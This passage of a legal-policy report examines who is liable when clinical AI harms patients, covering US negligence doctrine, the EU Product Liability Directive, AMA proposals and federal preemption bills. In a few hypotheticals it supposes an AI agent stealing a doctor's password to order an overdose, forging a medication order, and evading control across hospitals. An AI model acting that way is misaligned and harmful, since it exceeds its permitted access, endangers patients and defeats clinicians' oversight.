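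If the doctor had consulted a general chatbot directly, the developer would be the maker of the finished product and couldn't use the component defence. It would instead argue that the doctor misused the chatbot, citing terms that restrict medical use. That argument would be less convincing if the developer had advertised the chatbot's diagnostic ability.

### What a breach of a frontier law could prove

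The state frontier laws give the patient no right to sue, but her family could try to use a violation in an ordinary negligence case. Under a rule often called negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can in many states establish negligence or create a presumption of it, if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect people like the patient.

A missed cancer probably does not meet that test, because a court is unlikely to conclude that legislators wrote the frontier laws to improve diagnosis. An AI agent stealing a doctor's password and ordering an overdose is closer to the harm they had in mind. Even then, a judge in New York or Illinois might hesitate to apply the law in a patient's lawsuit, because both legislatures refused to let private people enforce it.

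A published framework may be more useful as ordinary evidence. Suppose the developer promised to run a full set of tests before every major update, skipped them, and released the version that missed the cancer. Courts often let juries consider a company's breach of its own safety rules without treating the breach as proof of negligence. The family would also have to show that the skipped tests would have revealed the fault, and tests of whether a model helps people make nerve agents would not have shown that it misses lung cancer.

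A transparency report that restricts clinical use could weaken the family's case against the model developer but strengthen their case against a vendor that ignored the restriction. An audit that found careless handling of updates could lead the family's lawyers to request the internal records behind it.

Complying with a frontier AI safety law gives a developer only modest protection from liability. Courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as some evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find it insufficient. In a diagnostic case, proof that the developer followed SB 53 should carry little weight because the law doesn't address diagnostic accuracy. None of the three frontier laws protects a compliant developer the way premarket approval protects a device maker.

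### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European patients will find it easier to claim compensation from the companies that make AI products. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which member states must write into their own law, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that was unclear about software, and expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computer or through the cloud.

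A patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that the company was careless. If the patient shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the AI Act's duties for medical devices begin in August 2028, a company that skipped the required accuracy tests could face this presumption.

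Another rule addresses the difficulty Cohen describes. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the patient shows that it is likely. The company can rebut the presumption. For the missed cancer, a family might show that the assistant repeatedly overlooked similar cases, and they wouldn't have to explain why.

The directive also covers component makers. If a defective model makes the assistant defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either company, and the two then settle their shares between them. The model developer is not liable if the defect came from the assistant's design or from instructions that the assistant's maker gave the developer. A company remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce, and it can't use a contract to limit what it owes the patient.

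Most countries still let a company avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a paid product is liable for the result.

A developer might also argue that a wrong diagnosis is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that dangerous advice in a health column, about applying horseradish to the skin, did not make the newspaper a defective product. The argument is weaker for a diagnostic assistant, because the directive's recitals name AI providers as manufacturers and because analysing a patient's data is the software's function, whereas a newspaper only prints a column.

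The directive doesn't cover the care that the hospital and doctor provide, so national law still governs claims against them. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made some of those claims easier by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and presume a causal link in certain cases. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Families in Europe may therefore find it easier to sue the software's maker than the hospital, while in the United States suing the hospital is often easier.

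### What doctors, hospitals and developers want

The AMA wants to move liability away from doctors. In November 2026 it called for state and federal laws to protect doctors when they use an AI product as intended and a patient is still injured, Bettelheim reported. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be liable for any resulting harmful errors.

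The best argument for this policy is that doctors cannot always check what the software did. An assistant might give plausible advice based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to see which data it used. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's view that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against harm from AI when much of its development and use is beyond their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes an earlier AMA framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems and criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses.

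This argument is much weaker for the former smoker. Her doctor knew her symptoms and history and could have recognised that she might have cancer without access to the model. Protecting doctors whenever AI is "used as intended" could also go too far, because vendors nearly always intend doctors to apply their own judgement. A well-drafted law would have to keep doctors liable for missing what a competent colleague would have noticed without AI. A speaker on an AMA panel, quoted in Medical Economics, told doctors that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" and also called for mandatory transparency from developers.

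Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI performs, because flaws are hard to find from outside. A rural hospital, for example, may have no data scientist. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that provider groups had asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for their devices' safety and performance. But hospitals still decide which patients the tool serves, how many staff supervise it and whether anyone acts on complaints, so they have a weak case for avoiding liability altogether.

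Developers can argue that the doctor sees the patient and is the last person able to stop a mistake. The supplier of a general model may not know that anyone uses it for diagnosis, and it can't easily set a price that covers injuries from every possible use. If courts made it pay for all of them, it could refuse medical customers, as some plastics suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Device makers add that the FDA already regulates them, and their trade group AdvaMed opposes monitoring burdens that aren't based on a product's risk.

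The last-chance argument is strongest when the doctor can realistically catch the error. It is much weaker when a product acts alone, or when a company sells it by promising that doctors will need less time per patient.

Some scholars would make compensation depend less on finding the careless party. *Machines Without Principals* (Vladeck, 2014) proposes strict liability for driverless cars, with the companies behind a car sharing liability as a common enterprise when nobody can trace the fault. Applied to medicine, this would spare the family an expensive inquiry into whether the prompt, the model or the records system caused the error. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (Maliha, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) discusses other options, including insurance and special no-fault systems. The United States already compensates some vaccine injuries through a no-fault fund, supported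 by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease covered.

No-fault systems still require someone to decide whether AI caused an injury, which is difficult because many patients who receive AI-assisted care would have become sicker anyway. A fund that pays regardless of fault also gives companies less reason to prevent errors, unless those with worse records pay more into it.

### Control, knowledge, insurance and adoption

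Part of the dispute is about who could have prevented the injury. Doctors blame the model, developers blame the doctor's decision, and hospitals blame the vendor's updates, and each is right about some errors. Making each party pay for what it controlled, as a well-drafted contract would, is fair when good logs exist. Without them, uncertainty about who was responsible can leave the patient uncompensated, which makes shared liability or the EU's presumptions more attractive.

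A developer may know of a weakness in a tool that a hospital could easily work around if it were told. The AMA's demand for performance data addresses this problem and would help even if courts kept the present rules. It could also increase doctors' exposure to liability, because a doctor who has read that a tool often misses lung cancer has less excuse for trusting it.

*Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (Khullar et al., 2021) found that 66.0% of the public and 57.3% of doctors would hold the doctor responsible for an error made with medical AI. Doctors were more likely than the public to hold the vendor responsible (43.8% compared with 32.9%). A law that shields doctors would therefore go against what most respondents in both groups thought at the time.

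AI products are hard to insure because insurers have decades of data on doctors' mistakes but little on AI's. If one AI-assisted consultation in a million led to a $2 million payment, cover would cost about $2 per consultation before expenses. At one in 10,000, it would cost $200, which is more than many consultations cost. An insurer that can't tell which rate is closer to the truth will charge a high price or exclude the risk. Some companies can buy cover, as Doctronic did for its prescription chatbot, but the risk of that narrow task is easier to price than the risk of general diagnosis.

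How much the family receives also depends on whether each defendant can pay. Suppose a jury divides the $2 million equally among the doctor, the hospital, the vendor and the model developer, and the vendor is bankrupt. If each defendant owes only its own share, the family receives $1.5 million. If each is liable for the whole amount, the family can collect all of it, and the three solvent defendants cover the vendor's $500,000. Those defendants will call this unfair, particularly if they could not have corrected the vendor's mistake. Requiring vendors to carry insurance would remove much of the conflict, although the premiums might keep some small companies out of the market.

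All sides also claim that their preferred rule would help useful AI spread. The AMA says that concern about liability makes doctors hesitate to adopt AI. Developers predict that liability would make them hesitate too, and the history of implant materials gives this some support. But Congress protected the suppliers of those materials, not the manufacturers of the implants. A comparable law for AI would shield a developer that sold an accurately described general model, while the company that turned it into a diagnostic assistant would remain fully liable.

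Shielding doctors would have a different effect if legislators did it before making claims against AI companies easier. Bettelheim quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, as saying that courts around the country are concluding that the companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. That may become true in medicine, but the family of the former smoker could not count on it today. The law defines her doctor's liability more clearly than any other defendant's, and the doctor or hospital probably has malpractice insurance. Without a claim against the doctor, the family would have to prove a software defect under unsettled law. Legislators could prevent this by using the same statute to give the family access to the vendor's evidence and require the vendor to carry insurance, or by creating a new duty of care for developers, as some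 bills propose.

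## Proposals that would change who is covered

Congress may replace the state frontier laws with a federal one. None of the main published proposals would rewrite the FDA's powers over medical devices or put new safety duties on a hospital that only uses a model. They differ mainly in how much state law they would preempt, or displace. That matters to hospitals because most AI rules that bind them directly are state laws.

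The outcome of these proposals is uncertain because any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 lapses with the current Congress, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can still veto whatever passes. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterm elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

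| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | New duties for hospitals that use AI | State laws on AI in care | Negligence claims | FDA's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | In force | None | Justice Department may challenge them in court | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June | None | Survive if they govern use | Expressly preserved | Unaffected |
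| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in July; lapses in January unless it passes | None | Nearly all survive | Not expressly preserved | Intact, with one narrow overlap |
| Senate draft of September | No published text | Probably none | Unclear, since it would override state AI laws | Unclear | Unclear |
| House plans of November | Plans only | Unclear | Stronger state laws would stand | Unclear | Unclear |

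### The executive order and the White House framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. WLF (2026), a legal foundation's blog, quotes its aim as a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 state ones. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so the order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to sue states. It also requires the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and attach conditions to some broadband grants.

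Lowenstein's *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (2026) names California's SB 53 and Colorado's 2024 AI act as possible targets for the task force. Colorado has since replaced its act with a narrower one that exempts most clinical work. Without a federal AI statute to rely on, the task force would probably have to argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected such an argument against California's rules on how farmers house pigs whose meat is sold in the state. A Texas rule about what Texas doctors tell their patients should be even easier to defend.

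In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for the statute it lacked. Under the framework, the National Law Review reported, states could not regulate AI development at all and could not burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. This "lawful without AI" test could override more health law than either of the House texts. Sending a patient a message is lawful without AI, so the test might override California's requirement for a disclaimer on AI-written clinical messages. The effect on Illinois's ban on AI therapy is less clear, because a person needs a licence to practise therapy but not to offer emotional support. Just Security uses the example of emotional support to criticise the test, because software that simulates a therapist creates risks of dependency and manipulation that an ordinary conversation does not.

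The framework would keep generally applicable state laws. A medical licensing statute should qualify, but a statute written specifically for AI probably would not.

The framework also includes what Proskauer, a law firm, calls "something like a liability shield" for developers whose models other people use unlawfully. If a doctor used a chatbot against its terms and a patient died, the developer would try to invoke the shield. The family could answer that breaking a company's terms is not a crime and that the model was at fault. According to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026), the framework favors lighter regulation over a new AI agency. The FDA would presumably keep regulating AI devices.

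### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would copy the main duties in the state frontier laws into federal law. It would add checks every six months by licensed private auditors. Most companies that only use AI would have no duties under its frontier rules (McGuireWoods, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026).

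The draft would also settle for small companies whether fine-tuning makes them frontier developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft limits the term to companies with more than $50 million in revenue, so a start-up with less would not be a frontier developer even if it fine-tuned a model.

*The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It has no compute threshold, so it would protect the maker of a small retina-grading network as much as OpenAI. The bill would preserve state laws of general applicability, common-law remedies, and state laws on activities "upon or after" a model's deployment. A malpractice suit or a product-liability claim over a missed cancer could therefore go ahead. An FAQ from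 Trahan's office confirms that product-liability claims would survive.

The FAQ also says the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) observed that the bill does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. A hospital would notice little change, since developers would still publish transparency reports and state attorneys general could enforce the federal duties.

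Preemption drew most of the opposition. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the bill turns the floor on state AI legislation "into a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal frontier framework yet proposed but thinks its preemption makes it harmful on balance. Supporters reply that development is what needs a single national rule. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* stresses that states would largely keep their authority over deployment. That is a fair reply for medicine, where most state laws concern deployment. But Congress is wary of preemption in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Hooper Lundy reports objections to the June draft from Democrats worried about preemption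 and Republicans worried about innovation.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

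The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, took in more than $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Hardly any hospital group spends that much on AI, so the definition would exclude nearly all large health systems that fine-tune a frontier model. They might still have to produce the basic transparency report, because the bill keeps the ambiguous wording about whose computing counts.

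The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to report more incidents. The state laws require a report on loss of control only if someone is hurt, but the Act lists "loss of control" without mentioning injury. If a nurse caught an AI agent's forged medication order before anyone was hurt, the model's developer would probably have to report it to the Commerce Department. Developers would still not have to report an authorised update that doubled drug doses.

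Medicine appears in the bill mainly as a benefit. Auditors of the very largest developers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could cite faster drug discovery as a benefit, while ordinary medical errors would not count as catastrophic risk.

#### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could take effect as soon as the developer received it, without warning in urgent cases, and could last 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. An order would also apply to fine-tuned versions of the model unless the Secretary exempted them.

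This could stop a hospital's treatment-planning tool overnight because of a danger that has nothing to do with medicine. The vendor could not easily switch models, since the change might need a new FDA clearance. The order might not cover a hospital that runs its own downloaded copy and works alone, because it binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. Few lawyers would advise a hospital to rely on that reading, since the penalty can reach $10 million a day. The bill lets the Secretary write exceptions, so vendors of medical products would have good reason to ask for one in advance.

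The bill makes this procedure the only way for a federal agency to restrict a frontier developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The FDA normally acts because a device is unsafe or ineffective, so it would probably keep its powers. The two reasons could overlap if a frontier developer sold its own medical agent and the agent began to evade control in many hospitals at once. The FDA would then have to base its order on the device's safety, and the developer might argue that the agency's real reason was catastrophic risk.

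#### State laws and negligence claims

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, this restriction targets the three state frontier laws. California could argue that SB 53 does not impose "new" obligations, because it has been in force since January 2026. Unlike the June draft, the Act sets no end date for this restriction.

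It also lacks the June draft's express protection for common-law claims. That could matter because the bar covers any "other requirement", and the Supreme Court counted common-law duties as requirements in the device-preemption case *Riegel v. Medtronic*. A developer might use that argument against a claim that it failed to audit its model for catastrophic risks. The argument should fail against a claim about a missed cancer, which has nothing to do with catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or reports to government. Adding one sentence from the June draft would settle the matter.

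### The Senate draft and other bills

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. That duty would not help a patient who received a wrong diagnosis, because it is limited to catastrophic risk. The government could block unsafe releases, and companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but without a text it is unclear whether that includes state laws on AI in health care.

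Unlike proposals to preempt state law, House plans of November 2026 would set a federal minimum and leave stronger state laws in force. A Colorado hospital would therefore keep its state duties, and a developer would follow whichever rule was stricter.

Some older bills go further than the current drafts. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring federal testing of the most powerful models before release. In 2025, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law. It is the pending bill most relevant to injured patients, and it also covers deployers that substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. A hospital that fine-tuned a diagnostic model could therefore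 face a product claim as well as a malpractice suit.

### How a court would sort a state health-AI law

The June draft's preemption depends on the distinction between developing a model and using it. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that many state laws do not separate the two neatly. A court would start with the definitions. "Development" means the work a developer does on a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. "Deploy" means to make the model available for use, copying or combination with other software.

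The court would then ask whom the state law binds, when the duty applies, and what that party must change to comply. Texas's rule that clinicians review AI-assisted records and tell patients about the AI is an easy case because it binds clinicians after deployment and requires no change to any model. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, DLA Piper expects laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to survive for similar reasons.

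The June draft would preempt a state law that required developers to test medical models for racial bias before release, because such a law regulates evaluation before deployment. If the state instead barred hospitals from using any model that had not passed the test, the law would regulate use, but developers would still have to run the test to keep their customers. A developer challenging the law would cite *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate. The state would respond that the June draft expressly preserves laws on the "use" of AI products, and it would probably win if the hospital could run the test itself.

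The FRONTIER Act sorts by subject instead, which produces different answers for some laws.

| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians tell patients about AI (Texas) | Survives | Survives |
| A licensed professional decides on insurance denials (California) | Survives | Survives |
| Nobody may offer therapy by AI (Illinois) | Survives | Survives |
| Developers test medical models for bias before release (invented) | Displaced | Survives, since bias is not a catastrophic risk |
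| Hospitals use only models that passed a bias test (invented) | Probably survives | Survives |
| Developers report dosing errors to the state health department (invented) | Probably survives, since the errors follow deployment | Possibly displaced |

The last row depends on a loosely worded definition. The FRONTIER Act's incident-reporting category covers reports to government about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", which could include a dosing error. A court might read the category narrowly, because its heading refers to frontier AI and its examples are mostly catastrophic. Under a broad reading, states could no longer require model developers to report medical errors to them, and the federal bill would not require such reports either. This restriction on states would also cover reporting by vendors and hospitals that build or fine-tune models, because this section of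 the bill defines a developer without any size or compute limit. General laws that require every hospital to report serious medication errors would remain in force.

Fine-tuning also creates a problem under the June draft, because anyone who fine-tunes a model becomes the developer of the new version. Suppose a state required hospitals to test every AI tool before using it on patients. Testing a purchased tool is plainly part of using it, but the same test on a model that the hospital fine-tuned itself takes place before deployment and could count as development. The clause that preserves laws on the "implementation" of AI products should protect this rule, but adding a sentence that covers tests by healthcare organisations would prevent the dispute.

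### Whether frontier law should cover medical harm

Most of the current proposals would limit frontier law to catastrophic risk and leave medicine to health agencies. The argument for this is that a model's medical danger depends on how it is used. An FDA reviewer can judge a dose planner as patients and clinicians will encounter it, but a Commerce Department official who examines only the underlying model cannot. A second regulator could also slow the first, a complaint device makers have made in Europe. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the sponsors' announcement published by his office, Congressman Jay Obernolte defends the bill's focus on the largest developers and most advanced models.

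The weakness is that health agencies have little power over the company that trained the model. Defenders can reply that Congress should strengthen the FDA, for example by letting it demand a model file from developers that sell to device makers. That is a good answer in principle, but neither the sponsors' summary of the June draft nor the FRONTIER Act's summary lists a provision on the FDA or health care.

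Other proposals would extend developers' duties to foreseeable medical harm, as the AI LEAD Act would through liability. One fault in a general model can reach patients through many products. If 40 vendors build on a model and each has a 30% chance of catching a given fault in its own tests, about 28 of their products would still have it. The developer would protect all 40 by catching the fault before releasing the model.

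But a developer cannot foresee every medical use, and the easiest way to reduce its exposure would be to ban medical use in its terms. Doctors would probably keep using the chatbot, with less support. Supporters could limit the duty to uses that a developer advertises or knowingly supplies, which would stop a company from promoting its model's diagnostic skill while disclaiming responsibility for it. That version is defensible, but it still rewards a developer for not asking what its customers do. It would also be harder to enact. CSIS found that the most demanding state frontier bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

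A less ambitious rule would require developers to give vendors and hospitals the information they need to use a model safely, and to warn them about updates and known faults. This would place little burden on developers and would inform the people who can act on the information. The EU already requires some of this documentation. The June draft contains a small step in the same direction, a federal pilot programme for a model-documentation template that companies could adapt to particular sectors. The suggested entries include the model's release date, training-data cutoff, languages and terms of service, but not clinical measures such as its error rate on potassium levels.

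People who receive a warning may not act on it, and a developer can only warn about faults it knows of. In the blood-thinner example, one patient had died before the developer learned of the fault. A duty to warn others could still have protected patients whose hospitals used other products built on the model. Notice before the update would have done more, because vendors could have run their dosing tests first. A sensible rule would therefore require developers to give both kinds of notice and vendors to report faults to the developer.

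A state could try this without waiting for Congress. The FRONTIER Act's bar on incident reporting applies to reports to government, so it would not stop a state from requiring developers to warn hospitals about ordinary medical faults. The June draft would probably allow that requirement too, because the warnings come after deployment. A requirement to give advance notice of updates would be more open to challenge under that draft, since a developer could argue that anything it must do before releasing a new version is part of development.
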